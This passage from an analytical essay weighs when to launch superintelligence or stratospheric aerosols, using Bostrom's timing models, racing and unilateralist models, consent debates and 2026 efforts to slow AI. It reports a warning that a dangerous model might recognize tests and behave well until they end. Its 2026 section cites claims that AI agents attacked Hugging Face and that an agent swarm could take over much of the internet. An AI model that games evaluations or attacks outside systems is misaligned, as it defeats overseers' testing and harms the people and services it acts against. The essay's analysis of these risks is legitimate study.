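Someone who cares about the survival of civilization would weigh the launch risk against the background risk of extinction instead of the ordinary death rate. Bostrom mentions a simple model of this kind that Binder published in 2021. If civilization has a yearly chance $h$ of dying out while it waits, and a successful launch would end that danger, its chance of long-term survival is highest if it launches when the risk has fallen to

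$$\frac{h}{h+s}$$

Up to that point, another year of safety research adds more to the chance of survival than a year of background risk takes away.

This rule favors waiting much longer, because presumably far fewer than 2.5% of civilizations like ours die out each year. If $h$ is 0.1% and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 39 years, when the risk is about 1%. If $h$ is 1%, the best time is after 17 years, when the risk is about 9%. As with the survival threshold, hardship matters here only if it makes extinction more likely.

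How long to wait also depends on how much danger a successful launch would remove. If $h$ is 1% and success would only halve it, civilization's expected lifetime is longest if it waits 24 years, until the risk is below 5%.

The table compares the two rules by how each launch date would affect people alive now and civilization, assuming a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Launch date | Launch risk | Life expectancy of people alive now | Chance that civilization survives |
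|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | about 900 years | 80% |
| After 39 years | 1% | about 545 years | 95% |

Waiting 39 years instead of nine and a half raises civilization's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. But by then about 62% of the people alive today would have died, which is why their average life expectancy falls so much. A heart patient doesn't face this conflict, since only his own life is at stake.

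The disagreement is greatest when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who want the longest lives should launch the technology today, while those who want civilization to survive should wait 170 years.

Binder's model also shows how a safety improvement could lead to a more dangerous outcome, by prompting a frightened government to launch too soon. Suppose a government thinks it has a 5% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and treats its own destruction as the end of everything. It would launch once the risk of launching fell to 33%. If researchers published a discovery that cut that risk from 40% to 30%, the government would launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

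### A late pause

Safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI exists, while researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they could study it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after that, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns as only the hardest problems remain.

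Under the timing rule, this pattern favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 40% when AGI becomes possible and then falls at a continuous rate of 100% a year. At that pace, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 2%. But after one year, when the risk is about 15%, the easy discoveries run out and the rate drops to 5% a year. The threshold for launching then rises to 32%, so the pause should end immediately. Someone who cared about long-term survival and faced a background risk of 0.1% a year would wait another 40 years.

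In most of the situations he models, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He also finds that it is often worth reaching AGI sooner, so that this productive stage begins earlier. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice to go slowly once AGI is reached has more support than the advice to get there quickly. A month spent examining a dangerous system probably does more good than a month spent imagining one. But hurrying towards AGI is a good idea only if people can stop when they get there. A company that has hurried to beat its rivals will find them close behind when it should pause.

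Other changes around that time would also affect how long to pause. If AI just short of AGI helped people to make biological weapons or drew countries into a war, the death rate would rise and waiting would be more dangerous. Better medicine would lower the death rate and make waiting safer. If people's average remaining life rose from 40 years to 400, they could wait 34 years in the original example, until the launch risk was below 2%.

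### Launching after a test

If the date is fixed, people can't act on what they learn while they wait. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to the model. At the start, the decision-maker considers the risk equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. A test takes place each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its risk.

The average of the seven figures is 50% before any test. If the system passed a first test, the estimated risk would fall to about 20%, because safer systems are much more likely to pass. If it failed, the estimated risk would rise to about 80%. One result isn't enough to distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%, but it can reveal a terrible system fairly quickly.

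With tests like these, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, rather than a fixed date. In most cases the rule still leads to a short delay, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing always helps on average, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk.

Real tests may be less reliable than these. Häggström has warned that a dangerous model might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. If every dangerous model could do this, launching after repeated passes would be no safer than launching without testing. Bostrom points out that tests also help only if a failure can stop the launch.

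### Growth against extinction

A technology can also be dangerous for as long as people use it, as stratospheric aerosols would be. For example, in a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it before switching it off. According to Bostrom, how long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

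A worked example shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Running the AI for another year makes every later year better by a tenth of a year's income, but it adds a 1% chance of losing all those years, each of which is worth $v$. The planner should continue as long as

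$$0.1 > 0.01\,v, \qquad \text{that is, while} \qquad v < 10$$

As people get richer, $v$ rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra income. The table assumes that a year of life is currently worth six years' income. It uses the same kind of formula as before, but $\gamma$ now measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The table also shows what happens if a crisis first halves everyone's income.

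| How quickly extra money loses value | Starting from today's income | Starting from half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly ($\gamma=1$) | 40 years, total risk 33% | 47 years, total risk 37% |
| Faster ($\gamma=2$) | 4.5 years, total risk 4.4% | 11.5 years, total risk 11% |
| Faster still ($\gamma=3$) | 2.4 years, total risk 2.4% | 9.3 years, total risk 9% |

The planner in the first row accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. The planner in the second row stops once incomes have risen by 57%. They agree about the technology and its dangers, and differ only in how much they value extra income.

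Halving incomes adds about seven years in every row, because incomes take that long to return to their original level. For the two more cautious planners, halving incomes also more than doubles the acceptable risk. A poor society can therefore have good reason to run a dangerous technology that a rich one should switch off.

Jones found that the planner could accept a much larger total risk if AI also reduced deaths. A second decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the first, whereas a second car is worth less than the first. This finding is close to Bostrom's argument, and it means that the case for taking a large risk depends more on curing disease than on making people rich.

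Related work suggests that growth can eventually make people safer. Jones argued in 2016 that safety is a luxury that societies want more of as they get richer. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to extinction, arguing that humanity may be in a dangerous period, advanced enough to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. He argued that faster growth could shorten this period, even if it increased the risk for a while.

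### People who do not exist yet

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make the distant future a central concern in the field. Bostrom writes that he is leaving the impersonal view for later and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the first statement a deniability clause. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones, since policymakers may follow the advice and forget the qualification.

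In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic pointed out that by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If any of them had been able to take that gamble with a 97% chance of losing, we would almost certainly not be here.

Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated view, and that he would not defend it as the whole truth. He finds it useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments behave more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that countries plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive went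 on to lead happy lives.

Both of them can be right about governments, which plainly care somewhat about future generations, but less than about people alive today. Even a little concern for the future can justify a much longer wait. Another participant supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after eight months, which gives people an average of 1,120 more years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, and the launch risk falls from about 19% to about 6%.

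### What life-years leave out

People care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He wrote that the surgery comparison treats the patient's own preferences as irrelevant.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but doubted that all of them favour waiting. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have long lives ahead of them anyway, while they may want an earlier one, before she dies. He thought AI might help people understand the world better, since most already can't explain how their own devices work. He said the wish for the world not to end would need the separate analysis he had set aside.

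That last wish is the hardest to set aside, because existing people hold it. Someone on her deathbed may be comforted that her family, her language and her town will outlive her. If a launch failed, she would lose this as well as the little time she had left. So even on a person-affecting view, existing people can lose more from extinction than the rest of their lives.

Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject the idea of risking an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, even if the risk were 1%. A supporter of Bostrom's method could reply that these people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this reply a kind of paternalism, and he objects to it when the technology might kill everyone.

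He may be right about how people would answer, but the survey has not been done, so his prediction is weak evidence. People also tend to value extra life more when they are close to losing it. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is some evidence against the idea that life stops being worth much after 70, but much weaker evidence that people want to live for 1,400 years or would risk everyone else's life to do so.

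### The promised 1,400 years

Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But 1,400 years is what he expects if everything goes well, and in his model it is certain as long as the launch does not kill everyone. A superintelligence could be safe and still fail to stop ageing, or its owners could keep the treatment for themselves.

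Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which people gain only 20 years of life. The highest acceptable risk in his first model falls from 97% to 33%. In the timing example, the best wait rises from nine years to 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to below 7%. Much of the case for launching early therefore depends on a medical breakthrough that nobody has made yet.

A breakthrough in research on ageing might also come without a superintelligence. One participant in the discussion complained that Bostrom had modelled the pace of safety research in great detail but had not estimated the chance of such a breakthrough in the next few decades. Others suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good reason to wait longer. He noted that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone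 signs up for cryonics, though he thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough.

Failure may also be worse than death. Several participants worried about a future in which a few people, or the AI itself, kept everyone else in permanent servitude or torment. Bostrom's model gives every failure a value of zero. If failure were instead as bad as success is good, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%.

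### False precision

Bostrom's tables give precise-looking waiting times, including 3.1 days, 4.4 months and 335.2 years, for the same kind of decision. One reader wrote that he did not know what to conclude from such a wide range. Another recalculated the main table and found that one entry, 14.3 years, should have been about 31.4 years, which the formula confirms.

Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the formula. In the example with 10% progress a year, the best wait is about four years if the risk starts at 30%, nine if it starts at 50% and 14 if it starts at 80%. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost 0% to almost 100%, so they can't use the formula to agree on a date. They have even less evidence about how quickly research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

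The formula is more useful for checking an argument than for choosing a launch date. Someone who wants to launch soon must believe that another year of research would achieve little, that another year of waiting would do great harm, or that future people matter very little. A critic can ask which of these they believe and what evidence they have.

### How a pause can backfire

The timing models assume that people can choose a launch date and keep to it. In practice nobody has that much control, and an attempt to delay AI could do harm of its own. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen:

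- The pause may come too early, so people decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
- If people ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, they may stop listening to warnings.
- Bad regulation may produce paperwork instead of safety.
- Work may move to less careful companies or countries, or to the armed forces if the rules exempt them.
- Talk of a pause may convince governments that AI is strategically vital and make them compete harder.
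- Countries may cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict after accusing each other of cheating.
- A recession may follow, leaving people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over what there is.
- The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Governments may build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, and then keep it.
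- Chips and algorithms may continue to improve, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- Campaigners may become violent, or AI companies may unite against safety researchers.
- A temporary pause may become permanent.

The last of these could happen without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to get in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may think "not today" and set a later one. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one company or international body controlled the decision.

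These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is, so the list can't show that pausing is worse than not pausing. Some are also dangers of developing AI quickly, since rivalry can push AI into the armed forces whether or not anyone has called for a pause. He also accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

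The harm depends greatly on who pauses. Bostrom thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any company's present lead is only a few months. That might be enough for the first burst of research on a new system, but it is far too short for a wait of nine years, let alone 39.

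A government could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy or secret military work. An international ban could last longest and leave the fewest places to evade it, but it would also be the hardest to end, and its strict enforcement might become oppressive. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China if they are about equally advanced when dangerous systems are close. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest data centres were idle.

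## Who may take such a risk for everyone?

People could agree on the odds of a dangerous technology and still disagree about when to use it, because some have much more to lose than others. Whoever decides when to use a life-saving technology is choosing for both a healthy 20-year-old, who can wait decades for a safer version, and an 85-year-old, who can't.

### The argument from the worst off

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people should, because they lose less if the launch fails. The old and the sick also have less time to wait for better odds. The table uses his timing formula to show how much the two groups' interests differ, assuming that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

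| Years a person expects to live without the launch | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 50% |
| 20 | 4 years | 33% |
| 40 | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 70 | 14 years | 12% |

In the formula, the yearly chance of death is constant. Since children rarely die, a real child could reasonably wait longer than 14 years.

On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose half the world expects to live 20 more years and the other half 70. If everyone's years count equally, the best wait before launch is about eight years. If years count three times as much for the people with less time left, the best wait falls to just under six years, and everyone faces a 28% launch risk instead of 22%.

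Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left in which to wait than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap. He also questions whether the young should get extra weight on the grounds that the old are better off for having already had more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, it's hard to believe that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because she has lived less so far.

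The argument works only if the worst off share in the benefits. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but he sets aside the question of who benefits. In his simplest model, someone with 20 years left could accept a launch risk of up to 98.6% for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The limit would drop to about 41% if that person had only a 1% chance of ever getting the treatment, and to zero if they had no chance. A rich person with 40 years left and certain access could still accept 97%, so the rich would have more reason to accept the risk than the poor.

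Extinction would kill everyone, but the poor may suffer most from a less severe failure. A country with little stored food and no money to import more would struggle to feed its people if termination shock ruined its harvests.

Nobody has asked the worst off whether they want this gamble. The surveys that found that people in poorer countries view AI and reflecting sunlight more favorably did not ask about a chance of extinction. Bostrom warns that what people say they want may differ from what is good for them according to his model. For example, they may think the technology is more dangerous than he does.

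### Why informed consent doesn't scale

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. But the driver at least asks the passengers, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model has asked almost none of the eight billion people he may endanger.

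A surgeon needs the patient's informed consent. This works because one patient can refuse an operation without stopping others from having one. But people can't refuse to live in an artificially cooled climate while their neighbours accept it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson concluded in 2006 that informed consent can't simply be applied to such cases. Giving every affected person a veto would block almost all large projects, including safe and useful ones. Hansson thinks an arrangement without that veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Pak-Hang Wong discussed the same difficulty for geoengineering in 2016.

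Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and he says neither condition holds now.

There is no world election in which people could give this consent, and billions live under governments that don't hold free elections. A majority can also be unfair to those with the most at stake. People who will die within five years are a small minority, so they would probably lose a vote about whether to wait ten years. Children and future generations would lose the most from extinction, and they can't vote.

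Häggström's rule would also require a majority for launching but not for waiting, although people die in the meantime, many of whom never agreed to wait. Medicine has the same asymmetry, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save his life, but that patient is refusing only for himself.

Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would die before he could be asked. A government facing mass starvation might claim a similar right to act first and explain later. That claim would be more convincing in a sudden emergency than in a crisis lasting decades, when there is time to ask people.

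These are good objections to treating a majority vote as permission for anything, but they don't justify letting a few company heads decide, who represent the dying, the young and the unborn even less well than voters do. The limited evidence suggests that voters would not simply approve the current pace. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, though this doesn't mean they want it to stop, and people in poorer countries may feel differently.

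### The unilateralist's curse

Even a good rule about consent fails if one actor can ignore it and take the risk for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why this is likely to happen even among well-meaning people. Suppose ten countries can each use a technology that is in fact too dangerous. All ten study it carefully, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

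$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The country that acts is the one that has most overestimated the value of acting, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what a painting is worth.

Hardship can make the curse much worse. If it raises each of the ten countries' chance of misjudging the risk from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one acts rises to 65%. Hardship in a single country can have about the same effect. If nine countries keep their 5% chance but a famine raises the tenth's to 50%, the chance that at least one acts is about 68%.

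If no country could act until one other country independently agreed, the chance of a launch would fall from 40% to about 9%. If two others had to agree, it would fall to about 1%. These figures assume that countries make mistakes independently, but governments read the same reports and consult many of the same experts. If all ten made the same mistake or none did, the chance of a launch would be 5% however many of them had to agree.

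Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that anyone in this position give weight to others' decisions not to act. If nineteen countries with the same evidence have decided against aerosols, the twentieth should suspect that it has miscalculated. Sometimes the lone country will be right, and deferring will do harm. A veto also lets one country's mistake decide the outcome. If ten countries must all approve a project that is worth doing, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it.

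### The free driver

A desperate country may have correctly concluded that aerosols would be good for its own people and bad for everyone else. In that case, other governments' doubts give it no reason to stop.

The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem in a 2015 paper on geoengineering. Countries free-ride on emissions cuts because each would like the others to pay, so the world cuts too little. Cooling the planet with aerosols is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone, so the world may do too much of it.

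Suppose five countries want 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2 °C of cooling. The country that wants 2 °C can produce it alone, and the other four get 2 °C even though they want less. Weitzman proposed a supermajority vote instead. How large the majority should be depends on whether too much cooling is worse than too little. If each degree of excess does three times as much harm as each degree of shortfall, the best level is the highest that at least three quarters of the countries would support. In the example this is 0.3 °C, since four of the five want at least that much.

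However, a country that loses the vote is still just as desperate. If its cities are becoming too hot to live in, it will obey the decision only if the other countries can offer it something better or credibly threaten something worse. They would have some time to do so, because they would notice the flights while the programme was still small enough to stop safely.

The countries in most danger are often the least able to act alone, because many of them couldn't afford to run a large programme of flights for decades. The most likely free driver is therefore a large country with both dangerous heat and a capable air force.

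### Racing

Another reason for AI developers to act is that they expect their rivals to. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take, knowing that precautions slow it down. The fastest team launches its AI, and the chance that the launch is safe equals that team's level of precaution, which ranges from 0 to 1.

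Let a team count its own safe victory as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's safe victory as $1-e$. The number $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows how far ahead the leader is, the leader's level of precaution is

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the next team. A lead of 1 is just large enough to take every precaution and still finish first.

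Suppose the lead is 0.2. If the teams are bitter enemies ($e=1$), the leader can take only a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If $e$ is 0.25, the chance falls to 20%. The friendlier rival would rather lose to a careful team than win with a reckless launch, so it doesn't cut its own precautions to overtake.

Two countries close to war are likely to have a high $e$, so each would cut more corners to stay ahead. This makes hardship dangerous even apart from any desire for the benefits of AI. This effect may be weaker than in the model, because even a bitter enemy's victory is usually better than extinction, so a government that understood the danger should have an $e$ well below 1. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race anyway.

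Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's abilities, because teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners. An inspector who confirms that a rival is taking precautions makes it safer for a team to take them too, but revealing that the rival is two weeks behind may encourage the team to cut corners.

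### How long can abstention last?

If a group of countries agrees not to use a technology, a single launch in any year is enough to end the agreement. Suppose each country able to use the technology has a 1% chance per year of becoming desperate enough to do so, perhaps because of a famine or because its leader is gambling to stay in power.

| Countries able to act | Chance that all abstain for 50 years |
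|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.7% |

On these assumptions, countries can all abstain for decades only if very few of them are able to act, or if the others can stop one that tries. After one country acts, abstention is easier to restore with aerosols than with AGI, because governments could still persuade the country to wind down a small aerosol programme, but nobody would be left to negotiate if an AGI killed everyone.

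At present, though, fewer actors can build the most advanced AI than could fly aircraft into the stratosphere, and their data centres are hard to hide. An agreement to abstain is possible as long as both remain true. If better methods let thousands of groups build the same systems on ordinary computers, at least one of them would almost certainly do so.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It argues that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but it doesn't call for an immediate slowdown.

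The head of Anthropic went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that two things had changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposes three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees.
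- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. That's true, but companies are unlikely to trust an agreement that nobody can check. According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

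Governments moved more cautiously. Later in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They did not agree to slow down AI development. On 29 September, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside assessment.

Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the most important part of the accord may be the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors who agree to limit their products can break antitrust law, and Amodei had said the companies would need a narrow government waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Antitrust law, which is meant to protect customers from cartels,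 may therefore prevent the kind of agreement that the companies seem to need, based on the racing model.

Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants a regulator that can block dangerous models and a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this rule for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI replied with a plan to limit how far AI may surpass humans and raise the limit as safety methods improve, but it did not explain who would enforce the plan.

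As of early December, no agreement between companies or governments required anyone to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay, about 12% of a year, is also small compared with its recent acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

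### The case against an agreed slowdown

Many opponents worry that China would overtake the United States. Amodei shares this worry, which is one of his reasons for calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He estimates the American lead at 6 to 12 months. In September, he hoped that a slowdown would give safety research an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead.

Each month of slowdown may not take a full month off the American lead, however, because Chinese companies learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. If American companies released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make a similar argument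 for starting with American rules before seeking an international agreement. This is a good reason to think that American companies could slow down briefly without losing too much of their lead. It is less reassuring about a long slowdown, because Chinese companies that caught up would no longer need American models to learn from.

Others doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually seek such rules slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public. A company can also benefit from a rule that is good for everyone else, so its motive justifies examining the rule closely but doesn't justify rejecting it.

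Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its delay, because the company alone knew the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Investors did not seem to regard the delay as a great sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

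President Trump has called claims about AI risk a "hoax" and said he will do nothing to "stifle" the technology. But the accord he published says its commitments might one day become law.

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed legislation but doubts that the required risk reports would be hard for companies to game. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei would, the main obstacle is rivalry, which a verifiable agreement might overcome. If he would not, he must also show that AI can be built safely enough to justify the risk. Amodei says he believes that it can, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how the company would discover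 it was wrong.

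## How can the dilemma be avoided or made less severe?

An agreement to abstain from a technology is easier to keep if fewer people badly want to use it, or if using it is less dangerous. A patient who dreads a heart operation might exercise so that he needs it less, have another scan, ask for a smaller operation or try a drug. Governments have similar options, though some work much better for aerosols than for AI.

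### Improving the baseline

Baum points out that cutting greenhouse gas emissions helps whether or not anyone uses aerosols. For governments that want to hold warming at 1.5 °C, the table shows what changes if emissions cuts limit the underlying warming to 2 °C instead of 3 °C. It uses the earlier rules of thumb that half of the hidden warming arrives within a decade of a sudden stop in aerosol use, and that each degree of cooling takes 50 years to phase out.

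| | Underlying warming of 3 °C | Underlying warming of 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Warming people face without aerosols | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| Cooling needed from aerosols | 1.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Extra warming in the decade after a sudden stop | 0.75 °C | 0.25 °C |
| Length of a safe phase-out | 75 years | 25 years |
| Chance of a disaster during the phase-out, at 1% a year | 53% | 22% |

Emissions cuts can prevent an emergency more easily than they can end one. Wake Smith, a Yale lecturer, told Mongabay in 2022 that reaching net zero emissions would stop the planet warming but not cool it. Someone born in the year emissions reached net zero would spend their whole life at the peak temperature.

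Baum also suggests relieving poverty and other hardship to make an AGI less tempting. This would work if hardship were the reason for building one, and if the people helped could influence the decision. A government that might launch an AGI to end a famine would have less reason to do so if other countries sent food. But companies now build AI mainly for profit and to beat their rivals. Ending poverty would remove neither motive, and might even bring these companies more customers.

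Relieving hardship is more promising for aerosols, because a country would want them mainly to escape the heat. In the case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that not using geoengineering is a feasible option and perhaps the default. Commercial incentives drive the development of some other dangerous technologies, so the task for those is to steer that development.

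Help does the most good if it goes to the most desperate country that is able to act. In the earlier example, a famine in one of ten countries raised the chance that at least one country wrongly uses a technology to about 68%. Ending the famine would reduce this to 40%, while halving the chance of a mistake in all nine other countries would reduce it only to 60%.

In the case of AI, preventing war is probably more useful than relieving poverty. It makes abstaining safer and rivals less afraid of losing, so they have less reason to cut corners.

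### Learning more before choosing

Suppose a successful technology is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0 and the baseline is 80. The risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. Launching is worth 95 on average in the first case and 60 in the second, which averages 77.5, so it is better to abstain for 80. If research can reveal the true risk first, people launch when it is 5%, for an average of 95, and abstain when it is 40%, for 80. The average is now 87.5, so the research adds 7.5 to the value of abstaining without it.

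Research is worth less if people would make the same choice whatever it found.

| Baseline | Best value without research | Best value with research | Value of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 98 (abstain) | 98 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 (abstain) | 87.5 | 7.5 |
| 70 | 77.5 (launch) | 82.5 | 5 |
| 40 | 77.5 (launch) | 77.5 | 0 |

With a baseline of 40, people should launch even at a risk of 40%, so learning the risk would not change their decision and, by this measure, is worth nothing. In an emergency, they may also have no time for the research. They should therefore do it beforehand, while they can still reasonably decide against launching if the risk turns out to be high.

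Even a study that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would be worth 4 at a baseline of 80. Research that makes the technology safer is valuable even in desperate times. If it cut the higher risk from 40% to 10%, it would be worth 15 at a baseline of 40.

The last row of the table also depends on measuring outcomes by welfare. If hardship has made people miserable without making civilization less likely to survive, someone who cares only about survival has as much reason as before to find out the risk.

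*The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith 2022) uses an economic model of the climate to estimate what such knowledge about aerosols would be worth. In the model, aerosols might prevent from 45% to 99% of the damage from warming. Learning the true figure in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion, but learning it in 2120 would be worth only about $5 trillion, because nobody can undo the damage that happens in the meantime. Reducing the uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth around $4.5 trillion, while a research programme would cost about $2 billion.

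They also found that believing aerosols work perfectly, when they would prevent only about 40% of the damage, costs around $115 trillion, and that the opposite mistake costs around $95 trillion.

These estimates are good evidence that it matters how well aerosols work, but weaker evidence about the great downside dilemma, because Harding and his co-authors treat side effects as a small, known cost and leave out catastrophic failure. A calculation like this also needs a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering* (Zeckhauser and Wagner, 2019) warns that the climate involves uncertainty and ignorance as well as known risks. Researchers may discover a danger that nobody had listed.

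### Does research make use more likely?

Some people oppose research on dangerous technologies because they think it leads to the technologies being used. Harding and colleagues accept that it might. Research could create a group that lobbies for aerosols against the public interest, or give a hesitant country the confidence to act alone.

The example above shows when this objection is right. With a baseline of 80, people abstain if they do no research, so there is no chance of a failed launch. If they do the research, they launch half the time, at a 5% risk, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 2.5%. The average outcome is better, but someone who puts survival first has a reason to object. With a baseline of 70, people would launch without research at an average risk of 22.5%, and research reduces the chance of catastrophe to 2.5%.

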